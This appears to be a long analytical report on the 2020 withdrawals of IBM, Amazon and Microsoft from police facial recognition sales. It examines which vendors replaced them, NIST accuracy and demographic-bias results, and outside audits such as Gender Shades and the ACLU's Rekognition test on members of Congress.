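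The dates of this growth do not fit well with Smith's warning that a less careful company would take over the market. ICE already appeared in Clearview's leaked records in February 2020, and reporting at the time also named CBP and the Justice Department as users. Clearview then struggled to sell to the federal government for four years. Hal Lambert, who became co-chief executive in December 2024, blamed lawsuits and expected better from the new Trump administration, for which he had raised funds. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*, the company had $16 million in annual recurring revenue in early 2025 and was still unprofitable. If Clearview had taken over Amazon's market in 2020, it would probably have done better by 2025.

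Demand grew despite the withdrawals. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that the software had run one million searches by March 2023, and the number had doubled by the following year, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Part of Clearview's appeal is that it comes with billions of pictures scraped from the internet, whereas Rekognition customers have to supply their own gallery, as Washington County did with its booking photographs. Searching booking photographs is little help to a detective whose suspect has never been arrested, so that detective would have had a reason to try Clearview even if Amazon had kept selling Rekognition to police.

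Spending on the older suppliers is harder to determine because a state often buys face search as part of a larger system for fingerprints and booking photographs, and the contract may name only the integrator that sold it. Detroit is an exception. Its police had spent an estimated $1.8 million on their system, also from DataWorks Plus, between 2017 and 2021, and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. NEC's largest known federal work is with Homeland Security. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that NEC supplied the matching software for Mobile Fortify, the phone app immigration agents use to scan faces, and had held a $23.9 million contract with the department from 2020 to 2023.

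None of these buyers is known to have replaced a product from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. Detroit and Michigan had chosen their suppliers before 2020, and ICE had started with Clearview before Amazon's pause, although Amazon had pitched Rekognition to the agency in 2018. The contracts don't show whether any federal agencies would have bought from Amazon if it had kept selling, and it is unclear whether the pause covered federal agencies at all.

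### What the withdrawing companies did later

Amazon's one-year pause was due to end in June 2021. Congress had still passed no law in May, when Amazon removed the time limit. Its spokesperson would not elaborate, so the public does not know what would end the pause.

Reports that the Justice Department uses Rekognition raise the question of whether Amazon has kept to its pause on police use. The department's published inventory of AI projects listed an FBI effort called Project Tyr, which would customize Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and video that agents have lawfully obtained. This is compatible with the wording of the pause, which covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. The pause is narrow enough that the FBI can still use Rekognition for other work, although Amazon has closed the service to a sheriff's face searches.

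IBM's largest known move back towards police face matching was its 2023 contract with the British Home Office. In Britain, at least, IBM withdrew from one part of the system but kept selling another.

Microsoft tightened its limits. In June 2022 it restricted its face recognition service to approved customers and said it would retire features that guessed emotion, age and gender. In May 2024 it wrote the ban on facial recognition by or for US police departments into the terms of its Azure OpenAI service, through which customers rent OpenAI's models. This prohibited a use that was not possible in 2020, when no general AI model could usefully analyse a photograph.

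*Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) observes that two of the three companies that withdrew from selling face matching to police stayed "profitably interwoven" in the supply of police surveillance, by partnering with smaller vendors and providing cloud computing. A face search company can run its own algorithm on a withdrawing company's servers, and none of the three companies promised in 2020 to prevent this.

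Axon, the biggest supplier of body cameras to American police, had a much larger share of its own market. In June 2019, a year before the other announcements, it accepted its outside ethics board's advice and said it would not put face matching on its cameras for the time being. Axon's refusal was much harder to get around than Amazon's because a department that wanted the feature would have had to replace its cameras and the evidence storage that came with them.

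Axon's refusal lasted about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that compared passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The roughly 50 officers taking part did not receive alerts on the street, because the force was to review the results afterwards. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired Axon's ethics board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or evidence of benefit. Most of the board had resigned in 2022 over a different product, a Taser-armed drone.

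Axon's case suggests that a dominant company can keep a product off the market for years, but only while its own policy lasts. Its rivals had little reason to follow its example permanently, and its refusal did not stop police from running stills from body camera footage through someone else's software.

### A simple model of a withdrawal

The effect of a withdrawal on safeguards has two parts. The direct part comes from customers who switch to another supplier. The indirect part comes from any law or industry rule that the withdrawal helps to bring about, which binds every seller. In symbols,

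change in safeguards = *m* × (*S* − *L*) + *R*

where *m* is the withdrawing companies' share of the market, *L* is the quality of safeguards with the company that leaves, *S* is the quality with its successor, and *R* is the effect of new rules on the whole market. If the successor is worse, *S* − *L* is negative and the direct effect is a loss.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the model works. Safeguards are scored from 0 to 100. The leaving company scores 70, a weaker successor 50 and a stronger one 80. A new rule would raise every seller's score by one point.

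| Illustrative case | 2% share | 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker successor, no new rule | −0.4 | −8 |
| Stronger successor, no new rule | +0.2 | +4 |
| Weaker successor, plus the one-point rule | +0.6 | −7 |
| Rule needed to cancel the loss from a weaker successor | 0.4 points | 8 points |

If the company that withdrew had a 2% share, even a much worse successor barely lowers the average, and a modest rule more than makes up for it. If it had a 40% share, the same successor lowers the average 20 times as much, and only a strong law could offset that. Smith's warning and the ACLU's hope can therefore both be right about the mechanism but differ on the outcome, which depends on how large the company was and how much its exit changed the law.

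Two percent overstates the three companies' share of police customers in 2020. Clearview had 600 agencies by the lowest estimate and NEC had 20, so the three companies would have needed about a dozen police customers to reach 2%. Only one was publicly known, Washington County. Their share of spending was even smaller, since the county was paying about $84 a year for its searches.

The right value of *m* is the share the companies would have had if they had stayed, which could be a figure like 40%. The *Post* described Rekognition as easy to switch on, with no major equipment to install, and any small department could have afforded it at that price. But Orlando could not make its trial work even with support from Amazon's staff, and a cheap search of a department's own booking photographs does not replace a search of the whole internet. In the three and a half years between Rekognition's launch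 and the pause, Amazon gained two publicly known police customers and lost one of them, so reaching 40% would have required much faster growth.

The model also assumes every customer finds a replacement. If half of them stop running searches instead, as Washington County seems to have done, the direct loss halves, as long as an agency that runs no searches counts as neither better nor worse. A campaigner who wants fewer searches would count stopping as a gain.

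A change of supplier can raise one safeguard and lower another, so the calculation has to be done separately for each. The score for *L* should also reflect how customers used the product. Washington County's deputies used no threshold and did not have to record their searches in arrest reports, so a successor could have matched those safeguards without being very careful.

*R* is the least certain term, and it can be negative. A company that leaves gives up its influence over contract terms and technical standards, and its rivals may then have less reason to compete on caution. But if the share was as small as it appears from the records, the direct effect is close to zero whichever successor the police chose. Nearly all of the effect of the withdrawals, good or bad, must then come through *R*.

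### Records that would settle the question of replacement

Amazon's billing data would be the most useful record. It would show which law enforcement accounts were using Rekognition's face comparison functions in the spring of 2020, and how fast their number was growing. With that list, a researcher could ask each agency for its contracts and invoices over the next few years and see what, if anything, it bought instead. Microsoft and IBM could disclose the police tenders they had been preparing to bid for. The winners of those tenders took contracts that Microsoft or IBM might have won had they stayed.

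Police records could fill in the rest if agencies kept them properly. In the Major Cities Chiefs Association's *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021), representatives of facial recognition programmes and agencies across the country recommended that a department's policy name its vendor, system and gallery source, and that the department record the outcome of each investigation that used a face search. The recommendations are voluntary. If departments had followed these practices since 2019, their policies and records would show any change in supplier or results.

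The CBP contract has the most detailed reporting requirement so far. Each month, Clearview must report each user's name, email address and agency, the dates of each login, and the total number of searches, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Similar logs from every vendor would show whether searches moved between suppliers after June 2020 or the total grew. They would not show what an officer did with a match, and the contract does not make clear whether anyone keeps the search queries and results.

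Federal agencies' use is harder to trace because many could not say which systems their own staff were using. GAO recommended, for example, that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives start tracking which outside systems its employees search. GAO still lists that recommendation as only partly addressed, although the Justice Department issued an interim policy on facial recognition in December 2023.

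Anyone can request local records, though getting them may take patience. Five days after Amazon's moratorium began, Feathers (2020), in *Rekognition contracts and communications*, requested Washington County's Amazon contracts and its emails about the pause. The sheriff's office charged $51.50 and at one point declared the request closed, but eventually released the records. At the same price per request, asking all 1,803 agencies on BuzzFeed News's list what they used for face searches in May 2020 and a year later would cost about $93,000.

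## Accuracy and demographic bias in the systems police kept using

The withdrawals of June 2020 could hardly have made American police software less accurate that summer, because very few agencies lost their supplier. Over the next five years, the remaining vendors did much better in NIST's test. The best algorithm in 2025 missed about a fifth as many people in searches of booking photographs as the best in 2020. But the gap between demographic groups narrowed for some vendors and widened for others. Good results on booking photographs are also a poor guide to how well the software handles a blurred still from a shop camera.

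### Who took part in the NIST test

Microsoft is the only company that withdrew whose results can be compared with those of the vendors that stayed. In 2019, Microsoft and NEC topped several categories of NIST's one-to-many test, which included 203 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. Two of Cognitec's algorithms ranked in the twenties on mugshots. Idemia and Rank One also entered.

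Amazon and IBM had not submitted their software for NIST's testing, but outsiders had examined it in other ways. Buolamwini's Gender Shades study measured how well IBM's product guessed a person's gender, and the ACLU used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mugshots. Neither produced an error rate that can be compared with NIST's.

Clearview, the vendor that worried critics most, had no NIST results in June 2020. It entered the one-to-one test first and the one-to-many test in November 2021. In Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it had begun with the one-to-one test partly so that NIST would evaluate the algorithm's performance across demographic groups. Clearview then announced that it had the best result of any US-based company, and it finished in the top ten in several categories for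 investigative searches. For the first 17 months after the withdrawals, though, hundreds of agencies had access to a product that NIST had not measured.

### How the test works

Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST can run but cannot look inside. Entry is free, but a developer must show high accuracy in the one-to-one test before joining the one-to-many test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) reports that the main set of photographs contains 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, which NIST keeps private so that nobody can train an algorithm on them.

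NIST builds a gallery of 1.6 million or 12 million people and runs two kinds of search against it. The first uses images of 331,254 people who are not in the gallery, and NIST raises the threshold until only 0.3% of these searches, about 1,000, return anyone. The second uses images of people who are in the gallery, taken in a different calendar year from their gallery photographs. NIST measures the false negative identification rate on these searches at the same threshold, so companies' rates can be compared fairly.

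The choice of threshold can change the results considerably. In their February 2020 results, Grother and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of one false positive per 1,000 searches on a gallery of 12 million. Algorithms from NEC and the Chinese company SenseTime missed between 4% and 7% of the people they should have found. All the others on NIST's graph of leading algorithms, including entries from Microsoft, Idemia, Cognitec and Rank One, missed more than 10%. Four months before the withdrawals, a police department that wanted few false matches from a very large gallery would have done better with NEC than with Microsoft.

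The same algorithms look nearly perfect when run without a score threshold, as in most police investigations. The best failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches on good portraits. Vendors often quote such results, which don't count false positives.

### What the remaining vendors scored

The table gives miss rates on mugshots, with false positives held to 0.3% of searches, or a ranking where no such rate is available.

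| Company | 2019 to 2021 | 2023 and later |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | Topped several categories (2019) | 0.12% (January 2024) and 0.07% (early 2025), gallery of 12 million |
| Idemia | 0.16% (2021), gallery of 1.6 million | 0.12% (February 2023), gallery of 12 million |
| Clearview AI | First one-to-many entry in November 2021 | 0.23% (June 2024 algorithm), gallery of 1.6 million |
| Cognitec | Ranked in the twenties (2019) | No comparable rate |
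| Rank One | On NIST's graph of leading algorithms (2020) | Fourth-lowest miss rate in the one-to-one test (March 2026) |
| Microsoft | Topped several categories (2019) | No comparable rate |
| Amazon, IBM | Had not entered | No comparable rate |

Idemia's progress is larger than it looks, because the later result comes from a gallery more than seven times the size. ID Tech Wire reported the 2021 result, when Idemia led a field of 75 systems, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported the 2023 one. But a larger gallery raises a good algorithm's error rate less than one might expect. Biometric Update's *NEC tops several NIST facial recognition vendor test categories* reported in 2019 that one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.26% of people in a gallery of 640,000 and 0.31% in a gallery of 12 million.

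NEC led about half the categories in January 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that by early 2025 NEC's 0.07% error rate was the best in the world on the gallery of 12 million. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it now ranked first in every mugshot category and that its errors on border photographs were more than 40% below those of its 2025 entry. Those claims come from the company's own summary of NIST's results, which covers the categories where it did well.

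Clearview is fairly accurate, though less so than its reputation among detectives may suggest. The algorithm it submitted to NIST in June 2024 ranked 84th of 547 on mugshots. It missed about one person in 430, while the leading algorithm missed one in 2,000. Developers can submit several versions, so the 83 algorithms ranked above Clearview's did not necessarily come from 83 companies. Departments that adopted Clearview were using a less accurate algorithm than NEC's or Idemia's to search a far larger gallery.

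The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the lowest miss rate of any algorithm on mugshots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In March 2020, NIST removed images that should never have been in the test, such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. NIST (2021) noted that this lowered the miss rates of all algorithms, so a company that measures its progress from a 2019 score overstates how much its algorithm improved.

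### The version police run

NIST tests prototypes from the companies' research laboratories, but a police department runs whatever version its contract provides, which may be years old. Accuracy can vary widely even among one company's algorithms. In NIST's February 2020 results, an NEC algorithm built to process photographs quickly missed twenty times as many people as a slower NEC algorithm.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, slides for a talk that June, compares how older and newer algorithms handle two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The 2014 algorithms from NEC and Cogent, another supplier, failed to match the pictures, while Idemia's 2024 algorithm matched them strongly. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and tells agencies to write regular updates into their contracts. An agency that bought a state-of-the-art system from a remaining vendor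 in 2016 and never updated it would have gained nothing from the improvement in the table, and public contracts rarely specify which version is in use.

Even the newest software still makes some errors, most obviously with identical twins. When Grother and colleagues searched for one twin in a gallery that held the other, the sibling often scored above even strict thresholds. In an investigation, the twin would typically appear first or second on the candidate list. Twins and other multiples made up 3.3% of American births in the years before the 2020 results, so police searching a gallery of 12 million people regularly face this problem.

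### Errors that fall unevenly

NIST published its study of demographic differentials in December 2019, six months before the withdrawals. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on mugshots and on photographs from visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings.

In the one-to-many part of its test, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3%, 3% or 30% of searches for white men who were not in the gallery returned a match. It then measured how often people from other groups got a false match at the same threshold. NIST drew the galleries without regard to demographics, so they had the same demographic mix as the mugshot collection.

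Most algorithms gave more false positives for women than for men, more for people of African and East Asian descent than for white people, and more for the old and the very young. In one-to-one tests, false positive rates often differed tenfold between groups, and sometimes a hundredfold. Black women had the highest false positive rates in searches of American mugshots. Differences in false negatives were much smaller. False positives matter more in a police search because they give detectives an innocent person as a possible match.

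The algorithms also differed greatly. NIST detected no demographic difference in false positives in one-to-many searches by some accurate algorithms, including Idemia's and one of NEC's. Both companies already sold to American police. Two of the largest remaining vendors therefore had some of the best results on bias before any company withdrew, which is evidence against the assumption that the vendors that stayed were the careless ones.

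The newer figures are less comforting. Using NIST data from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists compared the false positive rates of the ten most accurate algorithms across demographic groups. The rate for people born in West Africa was on average about 23 times the rate for people born in Eastern Europe. The rate for women was 4.6 times that for men, and the rate for people over 65 was 2.9 times that for people aged 20 to 35. The gaps are larger for people who belong to several of these groups. At the threshold NIST used, the most accurate algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000.

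These are one-to-one comparisons between high-quality photographs of two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother's slides give an example of how such error rates affect a search. A gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software falsely matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons within the smaller group and once in ten million within the larger, and never across groups. A person who is not in the gallery then has about a 20% chance of a false match if they are from the smaller group (20,000 × 1/100,000) and a 0.8% chance if they are from the larger one. If police ran 1,000 such searches for each group, they would get about 200 false matches for the smaller group and eight for the larger.

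Grother calculates the number of false matches by multiplying three things: who gets searched, how often the software confuses people in each group, and who is in the gallery. An algorithm supplier controls only the second. Police forces that arrest Black people more often will have more of them in a gallery of booking photographs, and probably more of them among the probe images, so even a modest racial gap in the software's confusion rate leads to a larger gap in false matches. For the same reason, NEC or Idemia could do more for a Black suspect by closing the gap in their software than any supplier could by writing a careful contract for software with a large gap.

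The size of the gap is in dispute. Brendan Klare, who co-founded Rank One, told the Federation that in practice error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. He gave no published data, and Rank One, which sells to police, has reason to prefer the smaller number. But there is good reason to think the figure of 23 may overstate the problem for American police. It compares people born in West Africa with people born in Eastern Europe, and neither group is a close stand-in for Black and white Americans. Cameras, lighting and the number of clerical errors also differ between countries. If a clerical error attaches one person's photograph to another person's name, NIST's method would count the result as a false match. A ratio between two small error rates is also noisy. These problems don't fully account for a gap of this size across ten algorithms, though, and Grother's 2026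 slides show one 44-fold gap in an actual one-to-many test, with travellers' photographs from eight parts of the world.

The same data suggest that some vendors can narrow the gap. The Federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions over the years. Idemia, Rank One and Toshiba reduced all three gaps (region of birth, sex and age), SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Two of the three that improved sell to American police. Klare said NIST's evaluations had helped his company find particular gaps between racial groups and take steps to reduce them. IDEMIA Public Security also says it placed in the "top tier" for fairness on false positives in 2026, though the company chose that label.

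The ratio of error rates between groups has narrowed, but the fall in the error rates themselves also matters. If an algorithm's false matches fall from two in 100 searches for one group and one in 100 for another to two in 100,000 and one in 100,000, the ratio is the same but the disparity harms almost nobody. The Federation accepts this argument for unlocking phones but not for criminal investigations, where the photographs are worse, absolute error rates are far higher, and some evidence suggests that the gap between groups widens as the task gets harder.

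### From booking photographs to camera stills

A mugshot is an easy photograph. The person stands in front of a fixed camera and looks into it while an attendant checks the result. Grother and colleagues warned that accuracy would fall without these conditions, and NIST's other image sets show by how much. For Clearview's 2024 algorithm, with false positives again held to 0.3%, NIST reports these miss rates:

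| Probe image | Clearview AI | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Webcam picture | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Immigration kiosk picture | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Side view of the face | 12.9% | 4.6% |

Clearview missed nearly thirty times as many people in kiosk photos as in mugshots, and even the leading algorithm's misses rose almost ninetyfold. In the one-to-one test, the Federation of American Scientists found a smaller increase for the best mugshot algorithm in early 2026, about eighteenfold, from one miss in 500 to one in 30. Kiosk photos still show cooperative people standing close to a camera. NIST has no large collection of shop and street footage in which it knows everyone's identity, so nobody has a comparable figure for the images that detectives submit.

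Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution, which recent algorithms have widened a great deal. He put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs. Ten algorithms in 2026 found him from pictures with his face in shadow and even from one taken fully side-on, though he already knew he was in the gallery. Outside the envelope, the software can match strangers, which is a worse danger than missing a true match. In one of his slides, it gives a high score to a comparison between a face only 32 pixels wide and a stranger's portrait. A detective who enlarges a tiny face from the back of a shop may get a high-scoring false match because the picture contains so little information.

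Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested how poor images affect accuracy under controlled conditions. They generated artificial faces with a neural network, degraded them by changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution, and used an open-source algorithm to search for each degraded face in a gallery. Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, but false positives were highest when images were close to their original quality. Errors were more common for women and for Black faces, and most common for Black women.

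Their result on false positives seems to conflict with Grother's tiny face example, though the two may reflect different software and different kinds of image damage. The experiment's advantage is that the researchers knew the right answer to each search, but they used artificial faces and an algorithm that police do not use. They thought that even with the worst images, the technology remained more accurate than many traditional forensic methods.

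Britain has better evidence because its government paid for tests of the software its police use. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported on Cognitec's algorithm, which British forces used to search the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Cognitec also remained a vendor in the United States, although American departments might have used a different version or setting.

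According to the *Guardian*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the gap. The higher threshold reduced the gap considerably, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. A supplier with a strict contract might have prevented the reversal, but nobody has described such a contract between Cognitec and the police, and Amazon had not stopped Washington County from using no threshold at all.

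NPL (2025) has also tested an Idemia algorithm intended for British policing for accuracy and "demographic equitability". The Home Office said in December 2025 that the replacement for the older software had no statistically significant bias. If so, a force that switches between the remaining vendors can gain far more than it lost when any of the three companies withdrew.

### How much a better algorithm helps a detective

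Most investigative searches have no threshold, and then accuracy helps less than the NIST figures suggest. Let *g* be the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery, and *h* the share of those searches in which the software ranks the culprit first. A search without a threshold always returns a top candidate, so the share of top candidates who are guilty is

*g* × *h*

Suppose that half of the culprits are in the gallery. If an algorithm ranks the culprit first 90% of the time when the culprit is there, 45% of all top candidates are guilty (0.5 × 0.9). Raising that rate to 99.9% increases the share only to about 50%, because in the other half of the searches the culprit is not in the gallery and the top candidate is innocent.

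| Share of culprits in the gallery | Algorithm right 90% of the time | Algorithm right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% guilty | 20% guilty |
| 50% | 45% guilty | 50% guilty |
| 90% | 81% guilty | 90% guilty |

The answer changes much more from row to row of the table than from column to column. A vendor can make the culprit more likely to be in the gallery by offering a larger one, which is Clearview's selling point, but this reduces the privacy of everyone in it. A larger gallery also contains closer lookalikes, so when the culprit is missing, the innocent person at the top of the list will resemble him more. A better algorithm has the same effect because it finds the most similar stranger in the gallery more reliably, which makes that stranger harder for the officer to reject.

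A threshold has a much larger effect. In Clearview's mugshot results, 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match, and 0.23% of searches for people who are in it miss them. If half of the searches are again for people in the database, about 99.7% of the matches an officer sees will be correct. If the false positive rate for one group is 23 times as high, at 6.9%, about 6.5% of the matches for that group will be wrong. That is one match in 15 compared with one in 330, and the officer's screen would not show the difference.

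These numbers are for probe images of mugshot quality. With poor stills, the software would return far fewer correct matches above the threshold, and no one has measured well how many false ones it would return. The setting is free, so police could still have the protection, but the British forces decided that it lost them too many leads.

### Whether the withdrawals had anything to do with it

The pace of improvement hardly changed after June 2020. NIST has found that error rates have roughly halved every two years over several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Five years at that pace would cut errors by a factor of about 5.7. The best error rates fell by a factor of five on mugshots and by a factor of three in the one-to-one test. The withdrawals might explain part of those differences, but they are well within what one would expect from a rule of thumb.

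Grother and colleagues attributed the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which the industry adopted before the 2020 withdrawals, and reported that at least 30 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of 2013 by 2018. Many of the leading developers since then have had little reason to respond to what IBM, Amazon or Microsoft sold to American police. The top algorithm on mugshots in NIST's comparison with Clearview came from QazSmartVision.AI, a Kazakh company, and Chinese firms such as CloudWalk and SenseTime regularly led other categories.

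Microsoft had not been selling to US police departments, and its rivals kept submitting better algorithms to NIST's test. This weakens the argument that police lost a strong competitor when Microsoft withdrew and that the remaining vendors had less reason to improve. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Rank One's newest algorithm placed fourth on mugshots and fifth on border photographs in the one-to-one test of March 2026. The companies compete for airports, border agencies and banks as well as police, and a NIST ranking helps them sell to all of these customers.

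The withdrawals do not explain the trend in bias any better. Idemia and NEC already had one-to-many algorithms with no detectable demographic differential in 2019. The companies that improved later had been getting results from NIST every few months, and Klare credited those results for the improvement. SenseTime had the same information, but its gaps grew. If the withdrawals had frightened the industry into taking bias seriously, the gaps would probably have shrunk at most vendors after 2020, and they did not.

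Clearview's decision to enter the test is the most plausible effect of the withdrawals. It came after them, and Ton-That's stated interest in results for different demographic groups matches what critics were saying in June 2020. But Clearview was also facing lawsuits and trying to sell to federal agencies, which gave it other reasons to want a good score. If its rivals' exit did push it into the test, that would be a small gain for police already using its software, and it would have depended on Clearview staying in the market while critics were watching.

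## Who can test the systems police use

A developer has to submit its software before NIST can test it, so Clearview could stay out of the one-to-many test until November 2021. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had less control over who tested their face software because they sold it through the cloud to almost anyone who opened an account. Researchers and campaigners could upload photographs, record the results and publish the errors without asking permission. Most of what the public knew in June 2020 about bias in the three companies' software came from tests like these.

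### The portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians

Measuring bias takes enough faces from every group. For the best-known test, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined a US government benchmark and found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of it. They instead collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with many women legislators. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker".

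In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii that classify faces as male or female. They chose these companies partly because each had a public demonstration. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time, so they did not test it. They included Microsoft even though Gebru worked for its research arm.

The products were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the sample, accounted for at least 61% of each product's mistakes. Some African parliaments had published poorer photographs, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern.

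Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed the errors the way security researchers disclose a software flaw. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published them with the names two months later. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three products again, and through products from two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The researchers had not shared their collection of portraits, though IBM had built a replica of it.

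| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions, IBM within 66 days, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group in 2018 was about the same as IBM's a year earlier. Nobody had tested Amazon in 2017, so it may have been improving at its own pace, but the quick response of all three named companies suggests that publicity led them to improve.

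IBM reported that its new version had a 3.5% error rate on darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer.

Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports a more basic objection from Amazon. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, said that results from facial analysis could not show how accurate facial recognition was. He also said that the researchers had used an old version, and that Amazon's own test against a million images had produced no false matches at a 99% threshold.

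Wood was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks. Software can mistake a woman for a man and still find her in a gallery, and a police search does not depend on guessing her sex. *Gender Shades* gives a reason to suspect that the companies had also neglected darker-skinned women in their other products, but it contains no false match rates for those products.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, found another limit, which is that companies seemed to have fixed the feature that had drawn public criticism and left the rest. They tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. Amazon's gender classifier was now right 99.75% of the time, with a gap of half a point between the best and worst groups. But Amazon's and Microsoft's guesses about age both still had a gap of 29 points. Clarifai's gender classifier,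 which no outsider had publicly tested before, had a gap of 19 points.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The ACLU tested the function that police use. In July 2018 its Northern California branch loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them with a photograph of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software matched 28 members to other people's arrest photographs. The test cost $12.33. One of the 28 was Jimmy Gomez, who later pressed Amazon about its police customers.

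Twenty-eight false matches among 535 members of Congress is a false positive identification rate of 5.2%, if none of the members was in the gallery. The same software at the same setting would return a false match in about 42% of searches of a gallery ten times as large, by the formula that relates errors to gallery size. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. About one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with about one in 25 of the rest. The ratio is rough because there were so few errors, but chance alone would seldom produce such a difference.

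Amazon blamed the threshold setting, and a spokesperson told reporters that the default of 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that Amazon reran the test on a larger dataset and said it found no misidentifications. Wood recommended 99% in a blog post. In the extracts reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), he also wrote that police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow the field for a human to review.

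The ACLU answered that Amazon never asked customers what they were using the software for, so a police officer who opened an account got the same 80% setting. It also pointed out in *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO* that Amazon's own website used 80% in an example of checking users' identities by face.

Amazon's complaint was partly fair, because errors counted at an 80% threshold are a poor guide to errors at 99%. But Amazon assumed that police followed its advice to use 99%. The Washington County sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, used no threshold, so the ACLU had tested Rekognition at a stricter setting than the office used. Early in 2019 Gizmodo reported that one of the office's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden.

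Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored its recommended 99% confidence threshold were not using the product irresponsibly, and it would not say whether it tracked customers' settings. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects the company's statements. An Amazon blog post written with a police customer used 85% as an example. Amazon then recommended 95%, and 99% the same day. When reporters learned that Amazon had helped Washington County design a system that showed the five closest faces regardless of their scores, Wood defended the arrangement. About a week later, Amazon published guidelines that returned to 99%.

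### What outsiders can reach now

Outside testers' access had started to shrink before the withdrawals. IBM removed face recognition from its public cloud service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini named it. Raji and colleagues warned that business customers might keep using software that outsiders could no longer afford to check.

The June 2020 announcements stopped sales to police but did not affect researchers' accounts. A year later, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, could still test "readily available" products from Amazon, Microsoft and Megvii. They ran the celebrity photographs again and found that Amazon and Microsoft had become more than 15% less accurate at guessing age since 2019. The gaps between groups widened sharply when they used a free image editor to add visual noise, including a filter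 that scatters pixels to imitate a dirty or over-zoomed security camera. In one set of noisy pictures, Amazon's accuracy in guessing sex was up to 74 points worse for East Asian men. These tests again covered facial analysis, so they show how fragile the software was with bad pictures but not how often it would name the wrong person.

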